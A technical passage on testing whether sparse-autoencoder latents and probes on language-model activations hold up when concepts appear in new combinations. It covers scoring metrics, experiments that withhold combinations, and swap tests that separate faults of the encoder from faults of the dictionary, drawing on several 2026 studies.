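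## Testing concepts in new combinations

A latent can pass the tests described so far and still fail under a co-occurrence shift, where two familiar concepts appear together for the first time. Translating or paraphrasing the labelled examples does not expose this failure, because it changes the wording but keeps the same combinations of concepts. If nearly all of an evaluator's science sentences are positive in tone, their French translations will be too, and a latent that tracks positive sentiment will look like a science latent in both languages.

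### How a companion concept passes for the real one

Suppose half of the labelled sentences are about science, half are positive in sentiment, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.9. The labels then agree on 95% of sentences. A latent that fires on all positive sentences and only on those has an AUC of 0.95 as a detector of science. Its AUC is 0.5 on a set of sentences where the two labels are independent. It misclassifies every negative sentence about science and every positive sentence about anything else.

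New sentences from the same source as the training data would not help test new combinations, because they mostly contain the same ones. *From Sound to Sense* (2026), a study of spoken queries about aerial and satellite images, found that 277 of the 278 pairs of attribute and object in its 7,500 test queries also occurred in the training data. The only new pair was "brown" with "ground track field". A model could therefore score well on these queries by memorising the pairs.

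A latent for harmful requests could depend on blunt wording in the same way. It would then miss a polite harmful request, even if the evaluator had tested it on harm and politeness separately.

### Scores for several concepts at once

To find such latents, the evaluator needs texts labelled for several concepts, in which the labels are independent of each other. The evaluator can then compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) introduced earlier. The table gives invented correlations between three concepts and four latents.

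| Concept | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Past tense | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Matching each concept to its best latent pairs both science and positive sentiment with A, and the MCC is (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.90)/3 = 0.75. If each latent can be used only once, the best matching pairs science with B, positive sentiment with A and past tense with C, and the MCC is 0.72. Pairing science with A instead would mean pairing positive sentiment with D, which would lower the MCC to 0.63.

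Barin-Pacela and colleagues use one-to-one matching, while Mueller and colleagues let concepts share a latent, so their MCC figures are not directly comparable. One-to-one matching penalises a latent like A, which mixes two concepts.

MCC can be below 1 even when detection is perfect, because correlation also depends on how strongly a latent fires on each sentence. For example, a latent might fire on every science sentence and no others, in a dataset where half the sentences are about science. If the standard deviation of its strength on science sentences is half the mean, its correlation with the label is only 0.82, although its AUC is 1.

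The DCI-ES scores help to explain a low MCC. The evaluator trains a probe to predict each concept from all the latents and records how much each latent contributes to each prediction. Two of the scores come from this table of contributions:

disentanglement of latent i = 1 − H(Pᵢ)

completeness of concept j = 1 − H(Qⱼ)

Pᵢ is the share of latent i's importance that goes to each concept, and Qⱼ is the share of concept j's prediction that comes from each latent. H is entropy, scaled to be 0 when one entry has the entire share and 1 when all entries are equal. With four concepts, a latent that matters equally to two of them and not at all to the others has a disentanglement of 0.5. A concept spread evenly over 10 of 10,000 latents has a completeness of 0.75.

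Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe. Explicitness is high if a very simple probe does as well as a more complex one. (The S stands for size, which Mueller and colleagues leave out.) An SAE can score well on informativeness and explicitness even if no concept has its own latent, because the probe can combine any number of latents.

### Correlated concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues applied these scores to SAEs whose training data they controlled. They wrote a grammar that assembles English sentences from phrases and used it to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has four labels:

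- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

One sentence labelled active, present, neutral and science reads "The expert announces the parameters in recent days."

The researchers then selected training sentences so that positive sentiment and the science domain had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 1. In the test sentences, all the concepts were independent. They trained featurisers on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with three random seeds for each setting. The featurisers included ReLU and TopK SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders (the method of Joshi and colleagues), and SpADE SAEs, which compare an activation with each learned direction by distance. The researchers compared these with supervised probes, single neurons, an untrained SAE and public SAEs trained on large natural corpora.

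Supervised probes had by far the highest MCC. Probes, SpADE SAEs and most of the other methods were fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. Sparse shift autoencoders stayed stable until the correlation reached 1, as their theory predicts. For two balanced yes-or-no concepts with a correlation of 0.5, the labels still disagree in a quarter of the sentences. Mueller and colleagues list SAEs trained at correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so the decline could begin anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

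When they correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the probes' scores dropped sharply at a correlation of 0.9. This matters for the dispute over causes because supervised probes on raw activations degrade too, even though they have neither an SAE encoder nor a dictionary, so correlated training data are enough to cause the problem.

Some of the SAEs' decline may also be probe shift. To compute MCC, the researchers pick the best latent for each concept on training data, then measure its correlation with that concept on test data. If science and positive sentiment are correlated in the training data, the researchers may pick a positive-sentiment latent to represent science, even when the SAE has a good science latent. Picking the latents on balanced data would remove this ambiguity.

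The effect was hard to see in most of the reconstruction scores. On the test sentences, the ReLU SAEs for Pythia explained 99.6% or 99.7% of the variance whatever the correlation in their training data. For Gemma's TopK SAEs, the figure fell from 78.1% to 76.4% as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. The effect was more visible in Gemma's SpADE SAEs, which lost about 6 points.

The public SAEs, trained on far more varied text, had about the same MCC as the best ordinary SAEs trained on the generated sentences. They were much better at recovering past tense, especially on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need to curate data for particular concepts if their corpus is large enough. The result supports this for four common concepts, which any large corpus will contain in every combination. The support is weaker for the rare concepts that safety evaluators look for,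 because the few examples of these concepts may all come from similar contexts.

All the SAE types scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most latents therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Giving a probe more latents helped little beyond about 10, except with ReLU SAEs, where the gains continued even at 50. An evaluator who relies on one latent per concept will miss part of the concept even without distribution shift.

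Around half of the ReLU SAEs' latents were active at a time, compared with less than 1% in the public SAEs, so their results provide little evidence about the SAEs that people use in practice. The sentences also cover a much narrower range than natural text, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

### Steering one concept moves others

Good scores on these measures did not mean that the researchers could change one concept at a time. In their steering experiments, Mueller and colleagues set a single latent to five times its highest training value, added the resulting change to the activation and let the language model finish its computation. Probes on the final layer then measured how much the log-odds of every concept had changed. Selectivity compares the intended effect with the side effects:

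selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

The sum covers every value of the other concepts, such as past tense or negative sentiment. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve reported settings, and 0.62 in the other. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values, so each averages about half the intended effect. A few latents did much better, with selectivity above 1.

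Correlated training data doesn't explain this entanglement, since average selectivity for the ReLU SAEs on Gemma was 0.25 whether the training correlation was 0.1 or 0.9. The entanglement also doesn't directly contradict the high disentanglement scores, because the researchers chose latents for steering by their estimated effect on the final-layer probes, and these may not be the latents that best detect the concept. Steering at five times a latent's maximum also creates activations unlike any the language model normally produces. The steering results therefore count against using a detection score to predict the effect of an intervention, but they are not evidence that the latents detect the wrong concept.

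When the researchers steered two latents together, the sum of their separate effects did predict the combined effect almost exactly, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every setting. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) finds a less exact match across 57 combinations of model, layer and task. Adding up the effects of individual features explained most of the change in many of these combinations, but left some of it unexplained in all 57. The unexplained part was larger for recalling facts than for copying text or making verbs agree with their subjects.

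### Familiar combinations also change the code

Even an ordinary combination can change which latents are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun alone with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should stay active when those for "yellow" are added. In 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off, and more did so as adjectives were added. A TopK SAE always has the same number of latents active, so it has to drop some old ones to add new ones, but SAEs without that limit showed similar losses.

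They doubt that absorption is the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the language model may have computed the concept and then stopped representing it. If so, the loss reflects a real change in the activation.

Phrases like "yellow shovel" are common, and nobody withheld them from the SAEs' training data, so latents switching off on them is not evidence of distribution shift. An evaluator who sees latents switch off on a new combination therefore can't assume that novelty is the reason. The test needs a second SAE whose training data included the same combination.

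### Withholding one combination from an SAE

An evaluator can run such a test on natural text. They take reviews from ten domains, such as restaurants, films and electronics, and label each review as positive or negative. They then choose one combination of domain and sentiment to withhold, in this example negative restaurant reviews, and train a test SAE without it and a control SAE with it. The table gives a possible design, in thousands of reviews of equal length.

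| Domain | Test SAE: negative | Test SAE: positive | Control SAE: negative | Control SAE: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Each of the nine other domains | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| All ten domains | 450 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

Both SAEs are trained on 900,000 reviews, half of them negative and a tenth about restaurants. Simply deleting the negative restaurant reviews would have given the test SAE less data, less negative text and fewer restaurant reviews, any of which could make its latents worse. As in the reconstruction test, the two SAEs also need matching settings and several seeds each.

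The number of domains matters because it affects the correlation between "restaurant" and "positive" in the test SAE's data. When the totals are matched like this, the correlation is 1/√(d − 1) for d domains. With three domains it is 0.71, which is in or near the range where Mueller and colleagues saw most methods degrade. With ten it is 0.33, so a failure is more likely to come from the missing combination than from a strong overall correlation.

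*From Sound to Sense* uses a similar safeguard when it re-splits its data by combination of attribute and object. Every attribute and object still has at least two partners in the training data, so "blue ship" and "red car" stay when "blue car" is removed. The study withholds at most three combinations for any one attribute or object.

The evaluator then fits probes on the latents of both SAEs, using the same separate set of labelled reviews. The test measures different things depending on whether this set includes negative restaurant reviews.

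| SAE saw the combination | Probe saw the combination | What a drop on the combination reflects |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The combination is hard even when familiar |
| no | yes | Featuriser shift |
| yes | no | Probe shift |
| no | no | Both shifts together |

To isolate the effect of the SAE's training data, the evaluator compares the first two rows. In an invented example with both probes at the same false-alarm rate, the control SAE's probe detects 92% of negative restaurant reviews and 94% of other negative reviews, while the test SAE's probe detects 80% and 93%. The test SAE is 12 points worse on the withheld combination and 1 point worse on familiar ones, so 11 points are due to the missing combination.

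The evaluator should measure false alarms on positive restaurant reviews, because with positive film reviews a latent for restaurants could help to separate the two groups without representing sentiment. The evaluator should also score the best single latent from each SAE, since a probe that has seen the combination may learn to correct for faulty latents. A probe trained on the raw activations from the same reviews shows whether the language model distinguishes positive from negative restaurant reviews. It probably does, because the design withholds the combination only from the SAE.

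It is hard to remove a combination of concepts completely from natural text. A film review may complain about the dinner beforehand, and an automatic labeller will misread some sarcastic praise. Mueller and colleagues point out that in theory, a couple of examples in which one concept appears without the other are enough to tell the two apart. Any examples missed during removal therefore make the loss of quality look smaller than it is, and the evaluator should read a sample of the remaining text to estimate how many were missed.

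The test should be repeated with a different domain withheld each time, to show how much the result varies. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) tested text classifiers on CivilComments, which *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes as online comments labelled by whether they are toxic and which groups they mention, such as women or Muslims. Each test removed one combination of label and group from the training data. With ordinary training, accuracy on the combination where the classifier did worst was 61%, 64% and 38% in three of these tests. These were supervised classifiers, not SAEs, but a similar spread among SAEs would make a result from one combination close to meaningless.

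### What a public SAE can show

Most evaluators use a public SAE, so they can't remove anything from its training data. Negative restaurant reviews are common on the web, so the training data of an SAE trained on billions of tokens of web text almost certainly included them. For an unusual combination, such as a concealed objective described in polite legal prose, the evaluator can only guess whether the training data included it. Searching a similar corpus gives a rough idea of how rare the combination is, but no control SAE exists that differs only in whether it was trained on that combination.

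The evaluator can still withhold the combination from the probe by choosing the latents and fitting the weights on the other combinations only. Neuroscientists use a score of this kind, cross-condition generalisation performance, which is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to detect a variable under some conditions and tested under others. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies it to the raw activations of Llama and Qwen models that had to learn which response each nonsense word called for, while a hidden rule occasionally reversed all the correct responses.

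Zeng and Wang also measured whether the direction separating two values of a variable is parallel across conditions. In the review example, the evaluator would subtract the average activation for positive restaurant reviews from the average for negative ones, do the same for films, and compute the cosine similarity of the two differences. If the similarity is low, the language model represents negativity differently in the two domains, and a single latent for negativity may not exist in any dictionary.

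If a probe on latents fails on the withheld combination and a probe on raw activations succeeds, this SAE and this way of choosing latents are unsafe for that combination. A practical evaluation may need to know only that. But the result doesn't show that the SAE's training data caused the failure, because the evaluator may have chosen a companion latent when a better one was available. Choosing latents again using examples of the combination, as in the single-concept test, would show whether there was a better latent.

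A probe's success on unfamiliar data is weaker evidence that a network represents a factor linearly than its failure is evidence that the network doesn't. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed points with two known coordinates through small neural networks and trained linear probes to recover the coordinates. On data from the training distribution, the probes worked almost perfectly even on a network with random, untrained weights, once it had about 100 units. On data outside that distribution, probes on the random network did worse than probes on trained networks at small and moderate widths, but almost as well at large widths. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat generalisation to new conditions as a necessary sign of a linear representation, not as proof. The same caution applies to probes on language models, because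 their activations have thousands of dimensions.

### The missing benchmark

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, and they left creating one to future work. As of early December 2026, no such benchmark for featurisers seems to have appeared, although related fields have produced some of the parts.

*Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024), a benchmark for text generators, has the data closest to what this test needs. It collects four datasets labelled for attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense, with between 8 and 40 combinations each. In its simplest protocol, a few combinations are missing from the training data, and the generator has to write text with those combinations. The labels and splits could be used to test SAEs, but the benchmark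 scores the text a model writes, and it includes no SAEs trained with and without each combination.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on data in which some concepts never occur together. It uses about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the researchers assign each concept its own block of latents in advance. An ordinary SAE has to learn which latents belong to which concept, and a missing combination is likely to disrupt that step.

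Training the SAEs would take more resources than any other part of an SAE benchmark. Withholding ten combinations one at a time, with three seeds each, would require 30 test SAEs, plus the controls, for every language model and layer. A first version could take less work if it used the grammar from Mueller and colleagues, because the grammar's labels are exact and a researcher could delete every negative science sentence without missing any. This version would not show how SAEs handle new combinations in text written by people.

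## Finding out whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

When a probe on the latents fails on the target data but a probe on the raw activations succeeds, either the encoder or the dictionary may be at fault. Retraining the encoder won't help if the dictionary has no suitable direction, so the evaluator should find out which is at fault before choosing a repair.

### The swap test

Barin-Pacela and colleagues locate the fault by keeping the SAE's dictionary and changing only the way they compute the code. They compare three codes for each activation:

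- the encoder's code
- the code that FISTA finds when it starts from zero
- the code that FISTA finds when it starts from the encoder's code

If FISTA's codes are much more accurate than the encoder's, the dictionary is adequate and the encoder is at fault. If all three are equally inaccurate, the dictionary is probably at fault, because even a much better encoder could not produce accurate codes with it.

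In the earlier example with four concepts in three dimensions, per-sample inference with the same directions corrected the encoder's false readings on new pairs, so the encoder was at fault. Per-sample inference can't correct the hedging latent from the other earlier example, because the fault is in the dictionary. The latent's direction contains about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1. When concept 2 appears alone at full strength, FISTA with λ = 0.01 still gives this latent a strength of about 0.23, since that is the best code the dictionary allows.

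Running FISTA from two starting points mainly tests whether it has run for long enough. The optimisation problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum, and both runs should end at the same code. In the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the two runs agreed within 100 iterations.

The choice of the sparsity weight λ matters more, because a bad λ can make a good dictionary look bad. Barin-Pacela and colleagues first ran FISTA with λ = 0.1, although they had trained the SAEs with a weight of 0.0001. They then repeated the test with values from 0.001 to 2. For synthetic data with 5,000 concepts, the best value gave FISTA an MCC of about 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95. The poor λ had therefore made the encoder's contribution to the error look smaller than it was, but most of the gap between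 the encoder and the true dictionary remained even with the best λ.

A variant of the test keeps the latents the encoder selected and recomputes only their strengths. This shows whether the encoder picked the wrong latents or gave the right ones the wrong strengths. With 5,000 synthetic concepts, recomputing the strengths lowered the MCC, so the encoder had picked the wrong latents. Researchers who tried the variant on SAEs for a real language model found that full per-sample inference still did better, and concluded that it also chose better latents.

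### Checking each part against the truth

With synthetic activations, researchers know the true directions and codes, so they can check the dictionary and the encoder separately. They first pair each latent with one true concept, choosing the pairs whose directions match best.

The dictionary cosine is the average cosine similarity between the paired directions, and it doesn't depend on the encoder. Support precision is the fraction of active latents whose concepts are present, and support recall is the fraction of present concepts whose latents are active. Both ignore how strongly the latents are active. MCC measures the combined result of dictionary and encoder, so it can't be used to tell which one is at fault. An SAE with correct directions and an encoder that selects the wrong latents can have the same MCC as an SAE with wrong directions and an encoder that partly compensates for them.

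| Dictionary cosine | Support precision and recall | MCC with the encoder | MCC with FISTA, same dictionary | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | low | high | The encoder selects the wrong latents |
| high | high | low | high | The encoder selects the right latents but gets their strengths wrong |
| high | low only on new combinations | low only on new combinations | high | The encoder does not cope with the co-occurrence shift |
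| low | hard to interpret | low | low | The dictionary |
| high | low | low | low | The directions are too close together, too many concepts are active, or λ is wrong |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat support precision as a measure of the encoder, which is valid only if the dictionary is roughly right. If its directions are wrong, the pairing of latents with concepts is close to arbitrary, and even a perfect solver would appear to select the wrong latents.

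FISTA with the true dictionary gives an upper limit on how well the code can be recovered. If it fails too, the activations probably don't determine the code, and no change to the SAE will help.

### Ten thousand concepts and a missing combination

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from 50 to 10,000 concepts. In the main experiments, up to 10 concepts were active at a time, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from the training data and tested on those. The activations had roughly as many dimensions as per-sample inference needs, such as 47 for 100 concepts.

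The experiment compared SAEs with two alternatives, FISTA using the true dictionary and classical dictionary learning. The classical method alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary directions to reduce the reconstruction error. The table shows how well each combination of dictionary and inference method recovered the concepts.

| Dictionary | How the code is computed | MCC |
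|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | about 0.95 or more |
| From classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, but about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts |
| From the SAE | FISTA, from either starting point | 0.15–0.4 |
| From the SAE | The SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |

(The paper gives the lowest MCC for the true dictionary as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another.)

When FISTA used the true dictionary, a probe on its codes could also tell whether concept 1 was above half strength, with an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations at every size, so the problem was solvable. Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA made little difference, and the abstract calls the failure "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem".

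The cosines between the learned and true dictionary directions also suggest that the dictionary is at fault. They ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 depending on the type of SAE, while classical dictionary learning exceeded 0.9 with 100 concepts. The SAEs' directions had the right length, and rescaling them did not help, so the error was in their orientation. With 5,000 concepts, neither method found the right directions, and the cosines were only about 0.2 to 0.35.

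The collapse at large sizes may be due to too little data, since the experiment used 5,000 training examples at every size. With 10,000 concepts and at most 10 active per example, each concept appears at most five times on average. With 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning needed about 1,000 examples to reach an MCC of 0.98, which means each concept appeared up to 100 times on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dictionary learning would fail at 10,000 concepts with enough data.

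A shortage of data does not explain the SAEs' results at the smaller size. With 100 concepts, as the number of examples grew to 100,000, ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, while JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Probes on raw activations were not a reliable reference either. The paper shows this in its three-concept example, where the training data lack the pair of concepts 1 and 3. Suppose the three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the first is twice as long as the others. A straight line then perfectly separates the training examples in which concept 1 is above 0.5 from the rest. When concepts 1 and 3 appear together, the same line detects concept 1 only if its strength is above 0.5 plus half the strength of concept 3. On this pair, the probe misses half of the positive examples and gives no false positives, so its accuracy is 75%.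 When such a probe fails on a new combination, the concept may therefore still be in the activation.

In the larger experiments, classical dictionary learning beat the raw probe on new combinations when it had found a good dictionary, with an accuracy of 0.92 against 0.83 in one comparison. The SAE's codes were no better than the raw activations. With 10,000 concepts, the raw probe predicted one label well, with an AUC of about 0.93, but recovered little overall, with an MCC of 0.07 across all the concepts.

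### The TopK exception

TopK SAEs with 100 concepts do not fit the paper's conclusion. Their dictionary cosine was 0.93, and 90% of their directions were close to the true ones. FISTA with this dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations, and five rounds of classical dictionary learning raised it to 0.94. In a separate experiment of the same size, the encoder's codes had an MCC of only 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. About half of the latents the encoder selected were wrong. These results match the first row of the diagnostic table, so the encoder is at fault here.

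This exception deserves more weight than the paper gives it, because TopK SAEs were the only common type in the experiment that behaved like the SAEs people use. In the smaller experiments, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents at a time, with a precision of about 0.1, which is no better than random selection when 10 of 100 concepts are present. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data if nearly every latent may be active, so little in the training objective favoured the true one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise suggest that TopK learned a better dictionary because it enforces sparsity.

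It is unclear how far the exception extends, because the paper contradicts itself without explanation. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears at larger sizes, and its precision is 0.03 with 5,000 concepts. Since about 10 latents were active at a time, that is one correct latent for about every three input activations. But according to the captions of two figures, TopK's cosine is above 0.9 at every size and its precision is about 0.5.

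In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) found both faults in one synthetic experiment. The true feature strengths could be negative, which an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent with a single latent. That SAE learned a poor dictionary, and solving for each code separately helped little. When they let latents take negative values, the SAE learned a good dictionary, but its encoder could not make full use of it. Replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one removed nearly all the remaining error. The swap test could not have shown this fault in the encoder while the dictionary was poor.

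### Two conclusions in one paper

Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary in their conclusion, but write in an appendix that the encoder "remains the bottleneck". In the appendix experiment, they used 50 to 200 concepts and gradually increased the number of activation dimensions. FISTA with the true dictionary became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions passed the theoretical threshold, and classical dictionary learning did so at a slightly higher number. The SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5.

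This experiment shows that SAEs do badly on a problem that other methods solve, but not that the encoder is the reason, because the SAEs also had a different dictionary. The swap test is better evidence because it changes only one of the two. For the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, it shows that the dictionary alone was bad enough to keep the MCC low, though their encoders may have been bad too.

Most of the SAEs' failure in these experiments was present before any distribution shift, since their MCC was only 0.2 to 0.5 on familiar combinations. The effect of the shift is measured by the further drop from familiar combinations to new ones. This drop was large for the SAEs but small for classical dictionary learning, even at sizes where its dictionary was poor. In another appendix, replacing the encoder with FISTA consistently improved on the SAEs' codes, with the largest gains on new combinations.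 The dictionary therefore seems to limit accuracy on all data, while the encoder causes part of the extra loss under shift.

A smaller experiment supports this reading. In the three-concept case, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the training combinations, but failed completely on the new pair because the encoder assigned every activation to one of the combinations it had been trained on. If the codes were right in training and the decoder reconstructed the activations from them, the decoder's directions must have been nearly right too. In that case, the encoder caused the failure on the new pair, and making it more powerful had not prevented this.

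### When training data do not fix what a latent means

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a third diagnosis, in which neither the encoder nor the dictionary is at fault. They argue that SAE probes fail under distribution shift because the SAE's training data did not narrow down the possible features enough to determine which ones should carry over to new data. They describe this as a failure of identification. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative value, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of the latents.

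SAE training rewards sparsity and accurate reconstruction, but many different sets of features can do about equally well on both, so training does little to favour the right one. The paper compares this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. Similarly, a latent for sentiment and a latent for a mixture of sentiment and topic look alike until the data include a change in sentiment without a change in topic, or the reverse.

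If this explanation applies to the "living room" latent, the English phrase and its meaning nearly always occur together in the mostly English training text. A latent for either would then reconstruct that text about equally well, and training would do little to favour the one that works in French. This is plausible, but Joshi and colleagues do not test it, nor do they measure how many such failures their explanation accounts for.

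Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on the same kind of data will learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if reconstruction is accurate, concepts that appear together have distinct enough directions, and the combinations of concepts are varied enough. The last condition requires that, for every concept, some pairs of examples have only that concept in common, and that no two concepts always appear together. These conditions are not necessary, since sparse coding recovered all three concepts from the three-concept data, which violate them because concept 1 never appears without concept 2. They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, because some dictionaries allow several equally good codes for the same activation.

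Classical dictionary learning recovered the concepts from the same data on which the SAEs failed, at least with up to several hundred concepts, so the data must have contained enough information to identify them. Poor identification therefore does not explain the main synthetic results. It better explains other results, such as the decline of supervised probes on strongly correlated concepts in the tests by Mueller and colleagues. It also fits the result for the larger encoder in the three-concept case, because no training example determined what that encoder should do with the missing pair. Training data can thus fail to determine the dictionary, or fail to determine the encoder even when the dictionary is right.

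The argument for blaming the encoder comes mostly from work without distribution shift. O'Neill and colleagues, who proved that the amortisation gap exists, report that better inference recovers codes much more accurately for little extra computation. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute several faults to amortised inference, including absorption, splitting (several latents sharing one concept) and dead latents, which never fire. They found that many of these faults became less severe when they relied less on amortisation. However, they measured how an SAE divides concepts among its latents, not how much accuracy it loses on new text.

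A bad encoder can also cause a bad dictionary. During training, the SAE adjusts each direction using the encoder's codes, so wrong codes push the directions the wrong way. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, tested this link on synthetic data with an iterative method that has no encoder. When they removed the step that lets overlapping latents suppress one another, the method learned a worse dictionary, and the damage grew with the overlap between concepts. However, better inference is not always enough. On Gemma-2-2B, another iterative method, which trained its dictionary with a standard optimiser, detected concepts less accurately than ordinary SAEs.

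The swap test can't detect this link because it begins after training has finished. It can show that the dictionary is now at fault, but it can't rule out that the encoder contributed to the fault during training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' comparison with classical dictionary learning doesn't settle this question either, because the classical method uses per-sample inference while it learns the dictionary.

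### Results on Gemma and Pythia

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning on two language models, using eight text classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of probes on the dictionary learning codes, on an SAE's codes and on the raw activations.

| Model | Dictionary learning with FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |
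| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, dictionary learning beat a TopK SAE on all eight datasets. Its lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points on both Gemma and Pythia. On Pythia, that is about 14 of the 8,000 test examples (1,000 per dataset). The paper presents these results as a sign that dictionary learning is feasible at this scale, with 16,384 latents on Gemma, and the figures support that claim.

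These results are weak evidence about the cause of failures under shift, because the tests were in-distribution. The two methods also differ in both dictionary and inference, like the methods in the synthetic comparison. The Pythia experiment used only 50,000 training tokens, whereas the SAEs in the earlier comparison of web text and chat had 400 million. Such short training may disadvantage the SAEs or limit both methods, so the comparison is a poor guide to well-trained SAEs.

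### The swap test on a real model

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so most of the synthetic diagnostics cannot be applied to one. The swap does not require the true dictionary, though, and the evaluator can score it on labelled examples.

| Diagnostic on synthetic data | What remains on a real model |
|---|---|
| Encoder against FISTA, same dictionary | The same comparison, scored on labelled concepts |
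| Support precision and recall | False alarms and misses of single latents on labelled examples |
| MCC | MCC for the labelled concepts only |
| Dictionary cosine | Cosine with the difference between average activations with and without a concept, or agreement between SAEs from different seeds |
| FISTA with the true dictionary | No equivalent |

The difference between the average activations on examples with and without a concept is a rough substitute for the concept's true direction. If the examples with the concept also tend to contain a second concept, the difference includes the directions of both.

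Nelson and colleagues ran a version of the swap test that needs no labels. They trained several SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, paired up their latents, and measured how much the SAEs agreed on which latents were active. They then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit. This per-sample method adds the latent that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, recomputes the strengths of all the latents chosen so far, and repeats. The scores below are the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either, except in the last column, which gives the average cosine between paired directions.

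| Activations | Type of SAE | Encoders | Matching pursuit | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Synthetic | TopK with negative values | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK with negative values | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |

On synthetic data with a good dictionary, matching pursuit nearly doubled the agreement, so the encoder was at fault. On Pythia, it reduced the agreement for both types of SAE. This suggests that real dictionaries often allow several similar codes for an activation, and that a small change in the dictionary can lead a solver to a different one. The encoders may still be at fault on Pythia, because two encoders trained on the same text can agree by activating the same wrong latents.

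An evaluator can check for this by measuring how much the directions overlap. Nelson and colleagues take the 80 latents with the largest readings on an activation, which is twice the number that the SAE keeps active. They add up each latent's squared cosines with the others and average the totals. Random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, and the TopK SAE's directions scored 0.183. In SAEs with negative values, a penalty on overlap during training raised the agreement of matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472 but lowered the agreement of the encoders.

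Other tests of better inference on SAEs for real models have had mixed results. Vafaii and colleagues, summarising experiments by Sun and colleagues, report that further refining the codes improved reconstruction but hardly changed probe scores, although on Pythia-160M better inference made interventions on single concepts more selective.

An evaluator needs to compare familiar data with shifted data, which none of these tests does. The evaluator can make this comparison with the labelled sets from the single-concept test. They choose λ on the original data so that FISTA uses about as many latents as the encoder, and keep it fixed on the shifted data. They also fit a separate probe to each kind of code on the original data, because FISTA's strengths may differ in scale from the encoder's. Each FISTA iteration multiplies by the dictionary twice, so 200 iterations take about as much computation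 as 400 passes through the encoder, which is practical for a few hundred examples.

The table gives invented detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. The last row uses the dictionary of a second SAE, trained on the target data as in the reconstruction test.

| Dictionary | Inference | Original data | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE's | Encoder | 92% | 70% |
| Original SAE's | FISTA | 93% | 85% |
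| Target-trained SAE's | FISTA | | 91% |

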